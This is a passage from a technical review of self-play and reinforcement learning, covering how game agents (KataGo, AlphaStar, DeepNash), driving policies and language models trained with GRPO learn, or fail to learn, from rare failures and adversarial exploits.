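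They then trained the surrounding traffic so that a car's crash rate could be measured in fewer tests. The other vehicles mostly drove normally, but occasionally one made a dangerous manoeuvre at a chosen moment. Importance weights then corrected the estimated crash rate for these manoeuvres. On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 310 tests instead of once in 6.3 million. Estimating the true crash rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million.

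Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among simulated vehicles. Using a simplified model of normal traffic, they reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track.

They also found that the traffic should not learn only from its own current behaviour. If traffic trained this way misses an action that would probably cause a crash, it "will never find this missing crash". In their experiments, such traffic underestimated the crash rate. They therefore collected the training data with a separate, fixed policy that tried a dangerous manoeuvre, chosen using the risk model, with a probability of 1%.

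Self-play has the same problem, since the agent's current evaluations largely determine which positions it visits. But Go has no simple equivalent of a model that predicts collisions a second ahead. KataGo's value network can't fill that role for cyclic groups, because its estimates often stay high until just before the capture. If it gives equally high values to the positions after most moves, dense learning would treat those moments as uncritical and discard the examples that KataGo needs.

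### Restarting from stored positions

In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling tested Go-Exploit, which keeps an archive of earlier positions and starts some self-play games from them. This method doesn't require identifying failures. Depending on the version, the archive contains either positions that arose in games or positions that the search examined, including some that were never played.

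Four versions of Go-Exploit played against standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go. At the end of training, they scored between 59% and 64% in Connect Four and between 64% and 67% in Go. They learned faster than AlphaZero but did not necessarily have a higher maximum strength. Against a fixed opponent in Go, all the agents ended at similar levels. In Connect Four, AlphaZero with different settings could match Go-Exploit's final win rate, but it learned more slowly.

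Starting games from later positions makes them shorter, so the same amount of training produces more independent results. In Go, Go-Exploit completed over 147 games per training step, compared with about 75 for AlphaZero. In Connect Four, the figures were over 323 and 147. Go-Exploit also encountered more distinct positions, especially late in the game.

Go-Exploit's value network made better forecasts than AlphaZero's even in games from the normal opening position, the only games AlphaZero trained on. Its average squared error on positions from these games was between 0.21 and 0.24 in Go, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero, and between 0.15 and 0.17 in Connect Four, compared with 0.20. But Trudeau and Bowling measured these errors against the results of each agent's own games, so the improvement does not show that the forecasts were closer to the results of perfect play.

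They also gave AlphaZero KataGo's methods of varying the opening and trying alternative moves. In Connect Four, this helped only slightly, much less than Go-Exploit did. Adding KataGo's forced visits and its method of varying the amount of search to Go-Exploit made learning even faster.

Go-Exploit does not give failures extra weight, because it chooses starting positions from its archive at random. If loops are rare in the archive, they are about as rare among the starting positions. Archives of search positions might contain more loops, but only if the search examines moves that lead to them. When a game starts from a loop, the agent's copy still has to find the capture.

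### Self-play driving

Simulated driving tests these ideas at a much larger scale and under different conditions. Several cars can all reach their destinations, so one driver's success doesn't require another's failure. A collision or missed destination is also immediately visible, even if every driver expected to succeed.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produced 42 years of driving experience per hour on one computer with eight GPUs. The policy outperformed earlier ones on three benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers. They report that it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

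This is strong evidence that self-play can produce robust behaviour. Gigaflow varied the situations widely and gave each driver different preferences, so the same policy learned to drive both cautiously and assertively. However, *TerraZero* (2026), which presents another driving simulator, notes that Gigaflow's maps were all synthetic and its vehicles all moved in the same way. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with different software and a modified training process, but the resulting policies did not perform as well.

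In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the failures that remain after long training. They started with a policy trained for 100 billion transitions, each a single decision by one simulated vehicle. They tested it on BehaviorBench, a benchmark based on recordings of real traffic. Each task lasts about nine seconds, and a car fails if it collides, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal in time.

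The policy completed 68.4% of 1,000 tasks selected for difficult interactions between vehicles. In 23.1%, it ran out of time, often because it kept giving way to other cars. These failures are persistent and common, so giving them more weight would not address the main problem. Repeating the same behaviour produces more examples of the failure without showing the policy what it should have done.

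### How CounterPlay retries a failed task

During training, CounterPlay saves the full state of the simulation every five decisions. When a car fails, the method looks back over the 5 to 60 decisions before the failure and picks a saved state from which to retry. It uses the policy's own value estimates to make this choice. If the highest estimate in this period is V_max and the estimate at the failure is V_f, the threshold is halfway between them:

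V_threshold = V_max − 0.5 × (V_max − V_f)

CounterPlay picks the latest saved state with an estimate at or above the threshold. For example, if the estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.2, it picks the latest saved state with an estimate of at least 0.5. Restarting later might leave no time to avoid the failure, while restarting much earlier would include decisions that had little to do with it.

From this state, CounterPlay simulates the original driving style once and then tries five styles ranging from cautious to aggressive. The policy can already drive in all five styles because its original training varied the drivers' preferences. Every attempt uses the same random draws, so a different result is easier to attribute to the driving style. The other cars react to the change instead of following a recording.

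A retry counts as a success only if the car reaches its goal in time without colliding or leaving the road. It also fails if any other vehicle collides or leaves the road when it didn't in the original attempt, or does so earlier than it did then. CounterPlay then repeats the best retry with new random draws to check that it didn't succeed by luck. About 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those passed this check.

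Finally, CounterPlay trains the policy to reproduce the successful behaviour in its normal driving style by matching the probabilities of all available actions at each step of the retry. Ordinary self-play continues during this training. The whole process, including every failed retry, used one billion transitions, or 1% of the original training budget.

### What the retries achieved

The table compares CounterPlay with other ways of using the same budget. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are averages over eight kinds of surrounding traffic. A failed task scores zero, but the car is not penalised for collisions it did not cause. Completed tasks score higher if the car drives comfortably and keeps to its lane.

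| Training after the first 100 billion transitions | Difficult interactions | Randomly chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 66.8 |
| More ordinary self-play | 58.7 | 68.2 |
| Restart shortly before failures, same driving style | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| More practice on tasks the policy sometimes fails | 58.8 | 68.4 |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 | 75.9 |

A version of CounterPlay that kept all its other steps but did not change the driving style scored 59.8 on the difficult tasks, so returning to failures alone added almost nothing beyond ordinary self-play. Choosing a good restart point mattered less than changing the driving style, since a version that always went back 30 decisions scored 65.2.

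CounterPlay completed 45.9% of the difficult tests in which the original policy had run out of time, compared with 4.9% for more self-play. But it lost slightly more existing skill, completing 95.1% of the tests that the original policy had passed, while more self-play completed 96.3%.

CounterPlay used a small additional budget much better than ordinary self-play did. The comparison doesn't rule out that self-play could eventually fix the failures, because the ordinary training also continued for only one billion transitions. Doubling the original budget might have achieved more.

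Much of the improvement also comes from driving more aggressively. When Wei and colleagues set the original policy to its aggressive style, without further training, its score on the difficult tasks rose from 58.5 to 69.9. This is higher than CounterPlay's 66.6 in the normal style, but the aggressive policy also caused more collisions, in 4.4% of tests compared with 2.6% for CounterPlay. When both used the aggressive style, CounterPlay scored 73.6 and caused collisions in 1.9% of tests.

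A policy trained to imitate aggressive driving everywhere, without looking for failures, scored 65.4 in the normal style, close to CounterPlay, but caused collisions in 4.5% of tests. The search for successful retries therefore contributed more to safety than to the score. Repeating each retry with new random draws also mainly improved safety. Without this check, the score fell by only 0.4 points, but the rate of collisions the car caused rose from 2.6% to 3.1%.

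CounterPlay's gains over continued self-play were largest in traffic that didn't come from the same policy, including recorded human driving. This suggests the repairs were not limited to interactions with copies of the car. But all the methods started from one original policy, and Wei and colleagues have not tested CounterPlay on policies from other self-play systems. They also didn't measure what happened to other vehicles after training ended.

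CounterPlay's main limit is that Wei and colleagues selected its five driving styles by hand, so it can fix only failures that one of those styles avoids. It teaches the policy when to use behaviour the policy already has. Finding the capture of a cyclic group would require a skill that both copies of KataGo lack at their usual search depth.

### Could the same approach work in Go?

CounterPlay's rule of restarting from the latest position with a high value estimate would often fail in a cyclic attack. KataGo's estimate can stay high for several moves after its last chance to save the group, so the chosen position would already be lost. A Go version would have to restart from further back, perhaps trying several distances.

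The method would also need a better way to play the retry. Much deeper search might work, since it found the saving move in most of the test positions described earlier. It takes too much compute to use in every training game, but here it would be used only for the few games with an unexpected loss. The method would still depend on such a loss occurring first.

The methods differ in what they require:

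| Method | What it needs to know beforehand | What the simulator must allow | How it judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise weighting | A better move found by the search | Ordinary games | The search's result |
| Importance sampling, as used by Frank and colleagues | The rare event and its true probability | Changing how often the event occurs | Rewards |
| Dense reinforcement learning | A way to recognise critical moments | Controlling the surrounding traffic | Whether a crash occurs |
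| Go-Exploit | Nothing about failures | Starting from stored positions | The result of the game |
| CounterPlay | A failed task and alternative driving styles | Restoring the full state | Safe completion, checked by a second attempt |

Go easily meets the requirements for the simulator, because a program can start a game from any position. Judging success is harder, because the rules determine who won a game but not who should have won from an earlier position. If a retry saves a group only because the opponent overlooks the capture, CounterPlay's second attempt would probably succeed too, since the opponent would have the same blind spot.

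## Would different opponents expose the mistake?

A copy of the agent usually has the same blind spot, so exploiting that blind spot may take an opponent trained for a different purpose. No theorem guarantees that plain self-play will produce an unexploitable agent. The convergence proofs mentioned earlier assume exact best responses, which AlphaZero only approximates. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, give three reasons why reinforcement learning may never find a best response. The strategies may beat one another in a cycle, the learner may get stuck where no small change helps, or the network may be unable to represent the best strategy.

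### A strategy that beats only the current agent

Suppose a game has four strategies. A is the current agent, which overlooks a trap. B plays like A except that it answers the trap correctly. C starts to build the trap but never completes it, while D completes it. The table shows the average result of the strategy in each row, on a scale from −1 to +1.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
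|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, current agent | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| B, repaired agent | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| C, unfinished trap | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.2 |
| D, complete trap | +0.8 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0 |

D beats A and loses to everything else. Games against copies of A give the learner no reason to switch to B, because A and B both average 0 against A.

Gradual improvement doesn't lead to D either. Suppose the learner starts the trap with probability ε and, having started it, completes it with the same probability. Its average result against A is

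−0.6 × ε(1 − ε) + 0.8 × ε² = −0.6ε + 1.4ε²

This is negative until ε exceeds about 43%. At ε = 1%, the experiment lowers the learner's payoff by about 0.006 per game, so training pushes ε back towards zero. A direct search for a best response compares the complete strategies and finds D, which shows that A's exploitability is 0.8.

The cyclic adversary resembles D because it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. A training method that kept only generally stronger players would discard it. Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of non-transitive result, in which a player beats a strong opponent but loses to players that opponent can beat. They would have hesitated to call a program an attack if it had learned to play better Go than KataGo. Their search couldn't list every strategy, as the example does, so the adversary had to improve in stages, starting with wins against weak KataGo networks.

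### Fictitious play

Fictitious play keeps every earlier strategy in a pool and repeatedly adds a best response to the pool's average. In the example, the pool starts with A, so the first addition is D. Against an equal mixture of A and D, B averages 0.45 and D averages 0.40, so the next addition is B, which remains the best response from then on. After ten rounds, the pool contains A once, D once and B eight times, and the exploitability of its average strategy has fallen to 0.09.

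Keeping D in the pool stops the agent from returning to A. An agent that trains only against the latest strategy also moves from A to D to B, but it can then drift back to A, which does equally well against B. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's paper on a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, describes such forgetting as the most prominent drawback of self-play.

Fictitious play still depends on finding the best response. If the learner makes only small improvements, its answer to A may be another version of A, and the pool fills with players that all overlook the trap. Training KataGo against its own older versions would probably fail in this way because none of them had learned to attack loops.

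### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalised this idea in a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is a learner that finds an approximate best response. Each round has four steps:

1. Play the strategies in the pool against one another and record their average results in a payoff table.
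2. Use the table to give each strategy a probability.
3. Train a new strategy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new strategy to the pool.

The method is called fictitious play if the second step uses equal probabilities, and double oracle if the probabilities form a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table. In the example, double oracle adds D to A, and the equilibrium of this pool is to play D every time. The best response to D is B, so B is added next. No strategy beats the new equilibrium, so the process stops without ever adding C.

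With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may first have to add every possible strategy, as it does even in rock-paper-scissors. Lanctot and colleagues also warn that a response to an equilibrium may play badly in situations that never arise under that equilibrium, so they kept some probability on every strategy in the pool.

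"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" measures how closely agents adapt to their training partners in a game where two players earn points by tagging each other with light beams. Agents from separate but identical training runs earned 34% less together on one small map than agents that had trained together, and 72% less on a larger one. A parallel version of policy-space response oracles (PSRO) reduced these gaps to 5.5% and 15%.

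In Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck, PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of a neural-network version of fictitious play, but fictitious play eventually became less exploitable. PSRO won more against fixed, weaker opponents, so doing well against a varied set of opponents did not mean it was harder to exploit.

Filling in the payoff table also takes a lot of computation. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies simulating games as the method's main use of computing time. A pool of 100 strategies has 4,950 different pairings, and a pool of 1,000 has almost 500,000.

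### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players build an economy and command an army in real time while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind found that even fictitious play didn't produce strong agents for this game. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league, a growing pool of agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in others.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three types of agent:

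- **Main agents** try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games by ordinary self-play and 50% against past members of the league, chosen according to difficulty. The rest are against past exploiters and old opponents they can no longer beat, if there are any.
- **Main exploiters** play only against the main agents, or against earlier versions of them when the current ones are too strong. After joining the league, they restart from a network trained to imitate human players.
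- **League exploiters** play against the whole league and look for weaknesses that all its members share. They sometimes restart too.

When a main agent chooses a past opponent by difficulty, the opponent's weight is

(1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. Suppose the agent beats 99 opponents 95% of the time and one exploiter only 10% of the time. With p = 2, the exploiter appears in 77% of these games, compared with 1% if every opponent were equally likely. Vinyals and colleagues chose this rule because exploits are "strong but rare" strategies that an agent could ignore in an equal mixture.

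The league addresses both conditions for a corrective game. An exploiter is rewarded for beating the main agent, even if it would lose to every other opponent, so its training favors creating positions that the main agent misjudges. The weighting then makes the main agent face the exploit often enough to learn from it.

In a simplified experiment with one map and one pairing of armies, a measure of the league's resistance to exploitation rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both types of exploiter. Across the same three setups, the main agent's Elo rating against separate test agents rose from 1,540 to 1,693 to 1,824. Ratings can mislead, as another comparison showed. Pure self-play reached 1,519, close to the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and past opponents, but its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with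 about 70% for methods that included past opponents.

The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. Their opponents didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, so nobody could study it over many games, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. The league also relied on human games for variety, and DeepMind considered it almost impossible for the system to discover successful strategies without them. In Go, human games would give an exploiter little help in finding the cyclic attack, because people seldom play that way.

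### DeepNash changes the reward

In Stratego, each player tries to capture the other's flag with pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues considered it infeasible to estimate best responses during training for such a large game (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Their program, DeepNash, trains by self-play without search and adjusts the rewards to keep the two players' strategies from cycling.

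In each round, DeepNash compares its current policy π with a fixed reference policy π_ref. The adjusted reward for a move a is

r(a) − η ln [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

where r is the ordinary reward and η sets the strength of the adjustment. The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount. If the reference plays a move 1% of the time and the current policy plays it 0.01% of the time, η = 0.2 gives the move a bonus of 0.92. The adjustment therefore counteracts the tendency of neglected moves to disappear. Once learning settles, the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next round.

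Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. The first round started from a reference that chose heads 99.9% of the time and ended with one player choosing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Further rounds brought both closer to 50%. For simple games like this, the sequence provably converges to an equilibrium. DeepNash approximates the process with a neural network.

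DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players, but these games don't measure how exploitable it is. Its method also targets a somewhat different problem from KataGo's. AlphaGo Zero showed no sign of cycling between strategies, and a bonus for single neglected moves would not necessarily lead a copy of KataGo through the long series of apparently bad moves that builds a cyclic trap.

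### Self-play with a proof

Some self-play algorithms do come with a guarantee against the worst possible opponent. Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, developed one that keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the result for every move in every position. One player acts on the upper estimates and the other on the lower ones, so each is optimistic about its own chances. The gap between the estimates includes an exploration bonus proportional to

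1 / √t

where t is the number of times the players have tried the move in that position. Halving the bonus takes four times as many tries.

This bonus does not shrink when a move has a low prior, unlike the bonus in AlphaZero's search. In the earlier example of a three-move capture, White would keep trying the neglected moves until it had enough evidence to reject them, so it would find the capture. Cui and Du showed that a fixed collection of games must contain deviations from normal play, and this exploration provides them.

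The upper and lower estimates must bracket the value under perfect play and also allow for the best response to the opponent's current strategy. This stronger condition let Bai and Jin prove that the average shortfall approaches zero even when they measured every training game against an opponent that fully exploits the current strategy.

For games in which players take turns, the number of games needed is roughly proportional to

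H⁴S²(A + B) / δ²

where H is the length of a game in moves, S the largest number of positions possible at any one turn, A and B the numbers of moves available to the two players, and δ the allowed distance from equilibrium. Even a game with 10 turns, 1,000 positions per turn and five moves for each player would need about 10¹³ games for δ = 0.1, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Bai and Jin also prove a lower limit for any algorithm, which is about 10⁸ games for the same numbers.

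Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no learner could visit them all. But the calculation is too pessimistic for Go in some ways, since it assumes that the learner doesn't know the rules and learns nothing about one position from another, whereas KataGo knows the rules and generalises between positions. However, generalisation also causes its trouble with loops, and Bai and Jin left open whether their guarantees could extend to learners that generalise.

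### Do strong players stop going in circles?

Non-transitivity might matter less among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues propose that strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle and narrows towards perfect play. On this view, weak players need many different opponents to keep improving, while strong ones need few.

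Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then deliberately win or lose according to a prearranged list of who should beat whom. They can signal 1,000 bits this way while either player can still win. Nobody would play like this to win, so these strategies belong in the middle of the spinning top.

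The evidence that the top narrows comes from computer experiments. For each of several games, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 search programs of different strengths and compared their results. They used only a 3-by-3 board for Go and did not train opponents to exploit the strongest players, so their sample could easily miss a strategy like D.

The Go results conflict with the simplest version of the theory, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Under that version, the circle described earlier can't span several layers, so the adversary, KataGo, professionals and amateurs would all have to be in the same layer. Either that layer is extremely wide, or KataGo is much further from the top than its rating suggests.

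A looser version of the theory still holds, because it compares whole groups of strategies and allows a weak player to beat a strong one. Czarnecki and colleagues had also noted that reinforcement learning can find very weak strategies that still beat their target, and that such strategies may be a bigger problem for algorithms than for people. The theory may therefore describe typical opponents well but offer little insight into one trained to exploit a single program.

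### How much do varied opponents help?

Czempin and Gleave measured the effect directly in two simple games. They trained an agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting parameters, then froze the agent and trained new adversaries against it. In a two-player laser-tag game, adversaries needed on average fewer than 15 million training steps to outscore an agent trained by self-play for 25 million steps. They needed almost twice as many against an agent trained with 80 opponents.

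But all 80 opponents trained for as long as the agent, so the defence used 81 times as much experience as training the agent alone. The attack's training fell from about 60% of the defence's total training to about 1.5%. Adversaries that continued training also eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, while their results against the self-play agents got worse. Some self-play agents had been hard to exploit from the start.

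The result was clearer in the other game, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to infer it. Training against just two opponents made the inferring player considerably harder to exploit, and using 16 brought no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broadly different strategies a game allows, which need not grow with the number of positions. Go might need a large population because the cyclic attack has many variants.

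Fan and Farina (2026) show in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that making better use of each game can also reduce exploitability, without changing the opponents. They studied games with hidden information, where good players have to choose some moves at random. Ordinary training judges a move partly by the random moves that happen to follow it. Their method instead averages over the possible later moves, which makes the training signal less noisy.

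Exploitability fell by more than 15% compared with carefully tuned alternatives in medium-sized games, where it could be calculated exactly. This supports the idea that self-play learners suffer from weak training signals, but it does not show that less noise would correct a blind spot whose refutation never appears in the training games.

### Could a whole population share one blind spot?

Adding opponents helps only if at least one of them finds the refutation. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo came from separate projects, yet the cyclic attack works on all three. A population of such programs could play millions of varied games without any of them attacking a loop. Varying only the random starting parameters may produce even less variety.

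Exploiters are more promising because they have a different goal from the main agent. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that giving exploiters specific goals made them much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters. But someone has to choose useful goals, and a goal that leads to large loops is easy to choose only after people know about the weakness.

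Training different opponents also takes considerable computation. AlphaStar's league trained 12 agents for 44 days on 32 specialised processors each, or about 17,000 processor-days. In Go, training the original cyclic adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, so adding seven such adversaries would roughly double the total. Later attacks needed less, but they started from existing adversaries.

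None of these studies tested a league or response oracles on the cyclic weakness, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Tseng and colleagues came closest, with nine rounds of attack and defence. Each of their adversaries started from the previous one, whereas AlphaStar's main exploiters restart regularly. The final program still lost to a new adversary trained from an earlier starting point, which suggests that regular restarts could help in Go too.

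## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning lose the same signal?

After pretraining a language model to predict human-written text, developers often train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. This training usually involves no opponent, so most of it is not self-play. It still loses much of the signal from rare failures, because under a widely used method the model learns only from differences between its own answers to the same problem.

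### Comparing answers to one problem

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes G answers to one problem, and a grader gives each answer a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO needs no value network because it uses the group's average reward in place of a predicted one.

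If all the answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. Suppose the model fails a problem 0.1% of the time and writes 16 answers, the number used to train *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Then only 1.6% of groups, about one in 63, contain any failure.

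When one answer in 16 fails, the average reward is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The failure's advantage is −0.9375 / 0.242, or about −3.9, while each right answer gets about +0.26. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the failure's advantage would be only −0.94.

This compensates only in part, because the division also doubles the advantages in an evenly split group, from ±0.5 to ±1. Suppose we treat each problem as a choice between one right and one wrong answer. Without the division, the average push towards the right answer per group is about 250 times as large for a problem with a 50% failure rate as for one with a 0.1% failure rate. The division reduces that ratio only to about 125.

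*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all. All three had similar average success on new problems, but that average doesn't show which version corrects rare failures best.

### Why developers discard unanimous groups

As a model improves, it answers more of its training problems correctly on every attempt, so fewer groups in each batch contribute to the gradient and the gradient estimate becomes noisier. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore discards groups in which all answers succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling problems until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

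Discarding these groups loses no reward signal, since their advantages were all zero. The filter keeps a group that contains a rare failure, but it doesn't make that failure more likely. Suppose half of the training problems have a 50% failure rate and half have a 0.1% failure rate. A full batch of 512 groups would include only about 8 from the nearly solved half. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) similarly criticises DAPO for concentrating training on problems of medium difficulty. If every problem had a 0.1% failure rate, filling one batch would take more than 500,000 answers.

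Khatri and colleagues went further and permanently removed any problem that the model had solved at least 90% of the time. They reasoned that a problem that becomes easy usually stays easy. Average performance improved, but the model could no longer learn from its remaining failures on those problems, however serious they were.

Unanimous groups are common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in a run on mathematics problems with eight answers per group, the share of training steps with unanimous groups rose from 53.6% early on to 61.8% late in the run. In *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model learned to answer questions about driving scenes. By the end of 500 steps, all its groups were unanimous, so it learned no more from scenes it always got wrong than from scenes it always got right.

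### When every answer is wrong

A language model with a blind spot may fail a whole class of problems every time. The grader then marks every answer wrong, but GRPO can't learn from these results because it has no better answer to compare them with. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. The grader's results all contradict the language model's error, whereas the results of KataGo's own games mostly agreed with its error.

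More detailed grading can restore some signal. *RLVP* (2026) gives a programming model a bonus for actions such as running tests and a penalty for destructive commands or editing the test files. Four failed attempts to fix a bug can then receive different scores. This rewards better working habits but doesn't show the model the correct fix.

Early evidence suggested that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model choose answers it could already produce. In *DeepSeekMath*, training made the model's most common answer correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. However, Khatri and colleagues cite a later, longer run in which the model found solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities, so this limit is not general.

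### Starting from a rare failure

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested learning from rare failures most directly, in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They had a small language model answer each of 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times. It never failed on 2,455 problems and failed one to seven times on another 2,147.

Kim and colleagues took one wrong answer to each of those 2,147 problems and cut it off at a point from which the model reached the right answer about half the time. They then trained the model to continue from there. This resembles starting Go games from loops, or retrying failed drives from a saved state. The table shows the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

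| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 40.6% |
| Ordinary training on all 7,500 problems | 40.9% |
| Ordinary training on the 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7% |
| Training on 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |
| Starting from rare failures on the 2,147 nearly solved problems | 44.5% |

The model could therefore still learn from the nearly solved problems, but it learned little from them in ordinary training. Always cutting the wrong answer at the midpoint worked almost as well (44.3%) and avoided the work of finding the best place to cut.

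The model also became better at recovering from mistakes. When Kim and colleagues gave it the first 30% of a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 12.0 points before training and 6.5 points after. However, the start of a correct answer also helped it less, raising accuracy by 20.0 points before training and 12.1 points after. The model had apparently learned to depart from its earlier reasoning more often, even when that reasoning was right.

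The benchmarks don't show whether the original rare failures disappeared. When Kim and colleagues tested the trained model on the 7,500 problems again, there were still 2,124 that it failed between one and seven times in 128 attempts. Some of these may be problems it used to fail more often. A second round of training from new failures raised the average only to 45.0%.

The method also needs a failure to occur before it can use one. If a model fails a problem 0.1% of the time, there is an 88% chance that it won't fail in 128 attempts, so the problem would usually be among the 2,455 that Kim and colleagues left out. They tested one small model, only on mathematics, and note that collecting rare failures takes a lot of computation.

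### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model by a form of self-play, with one model both proposing and solving programming problems. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and, depending on the problem, has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that matches a set of examples.

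If the solver's average success rate on a problem is s, the proposer's reward is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The proposer therefore earns the most for problems that the solver solves only rarely. With 16 attempts, it earns 0.94 for a problem solved once and 0.06 for a problem failed once. If the solver fails a problem only 0.1% of the time, the proposer earns about 0.001 on average, so it gets almost no reward for finding rare failures. It also earns nothing for a problem that the solver always fails, which is how a severe blind spot would appear.

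A Python executor runs each proposed program on its input and records the output as the correct answer. It rejects programs that cause errors, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. It checks the solver's answers in the same way.

The executor checks answers against a program's actual output, which doesn't depend on what the model predicts. If the model, as both proposer and solver, wrongly predicts that a program will return 7 when it returns 8, the executor marks 7 as wrong every time. In Go, by contrast, when two copies of a player share a misjudgement, the result of their game can support it.

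The executor thus replaces an opponent who might miss the mistake, but the proposer still has to pose a problem that exposes it, and the proposer is the same model as the solver. Zhao and colleagues encourage variety by showing the proposer earlier problems and asking for different ones, but this doesn't guarantee that it will find a class of problems it has never considered.

Absolute Zero compares each reward with the average for all problems of the same type, whereas GRPO compares it only with the rewards for other answers to the same problem. If the model fails a problem every time, its answers therefore still get negative advantages, rather than zero as in GRPO. These discourage the wrong answers but don't indicate the right one.

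This self-play raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model, already trained on code, from 40.2 to 50.4 on programming and mathematics benchmarks. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. Zhao and colleagues did not search for blind spots, so the scores show broad improvement but not how many systematic errors remained.

### How much does an attempt teach?

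The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model gains about 3 bits of information per token, or word fragment, during most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, it may write more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a success or failure signal, which carries at most one bit. The essay warns that this shortage of information could be worse when developers try to raise reliability above 99%. By the earlier entropy calculation, a problem with a 0.1% failure rate yields one bit per 88 answers, or per 880,000 tokens if each answer is 10,000 tokens long.

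Self-play also keeps the success rate near 50%, an advantage that the essay *bits per sample* points out. A fixed collection of problems lacks this advantage because the problems don't get harder as the model improves.

Yet a few bits can change a pretrained model considerably. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1, supplied at most 5.3 million bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters (26 bytes) of a model, which raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same number of parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that rewards separate what matters for success from incidental details, while imitation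 treats every word as equally important.

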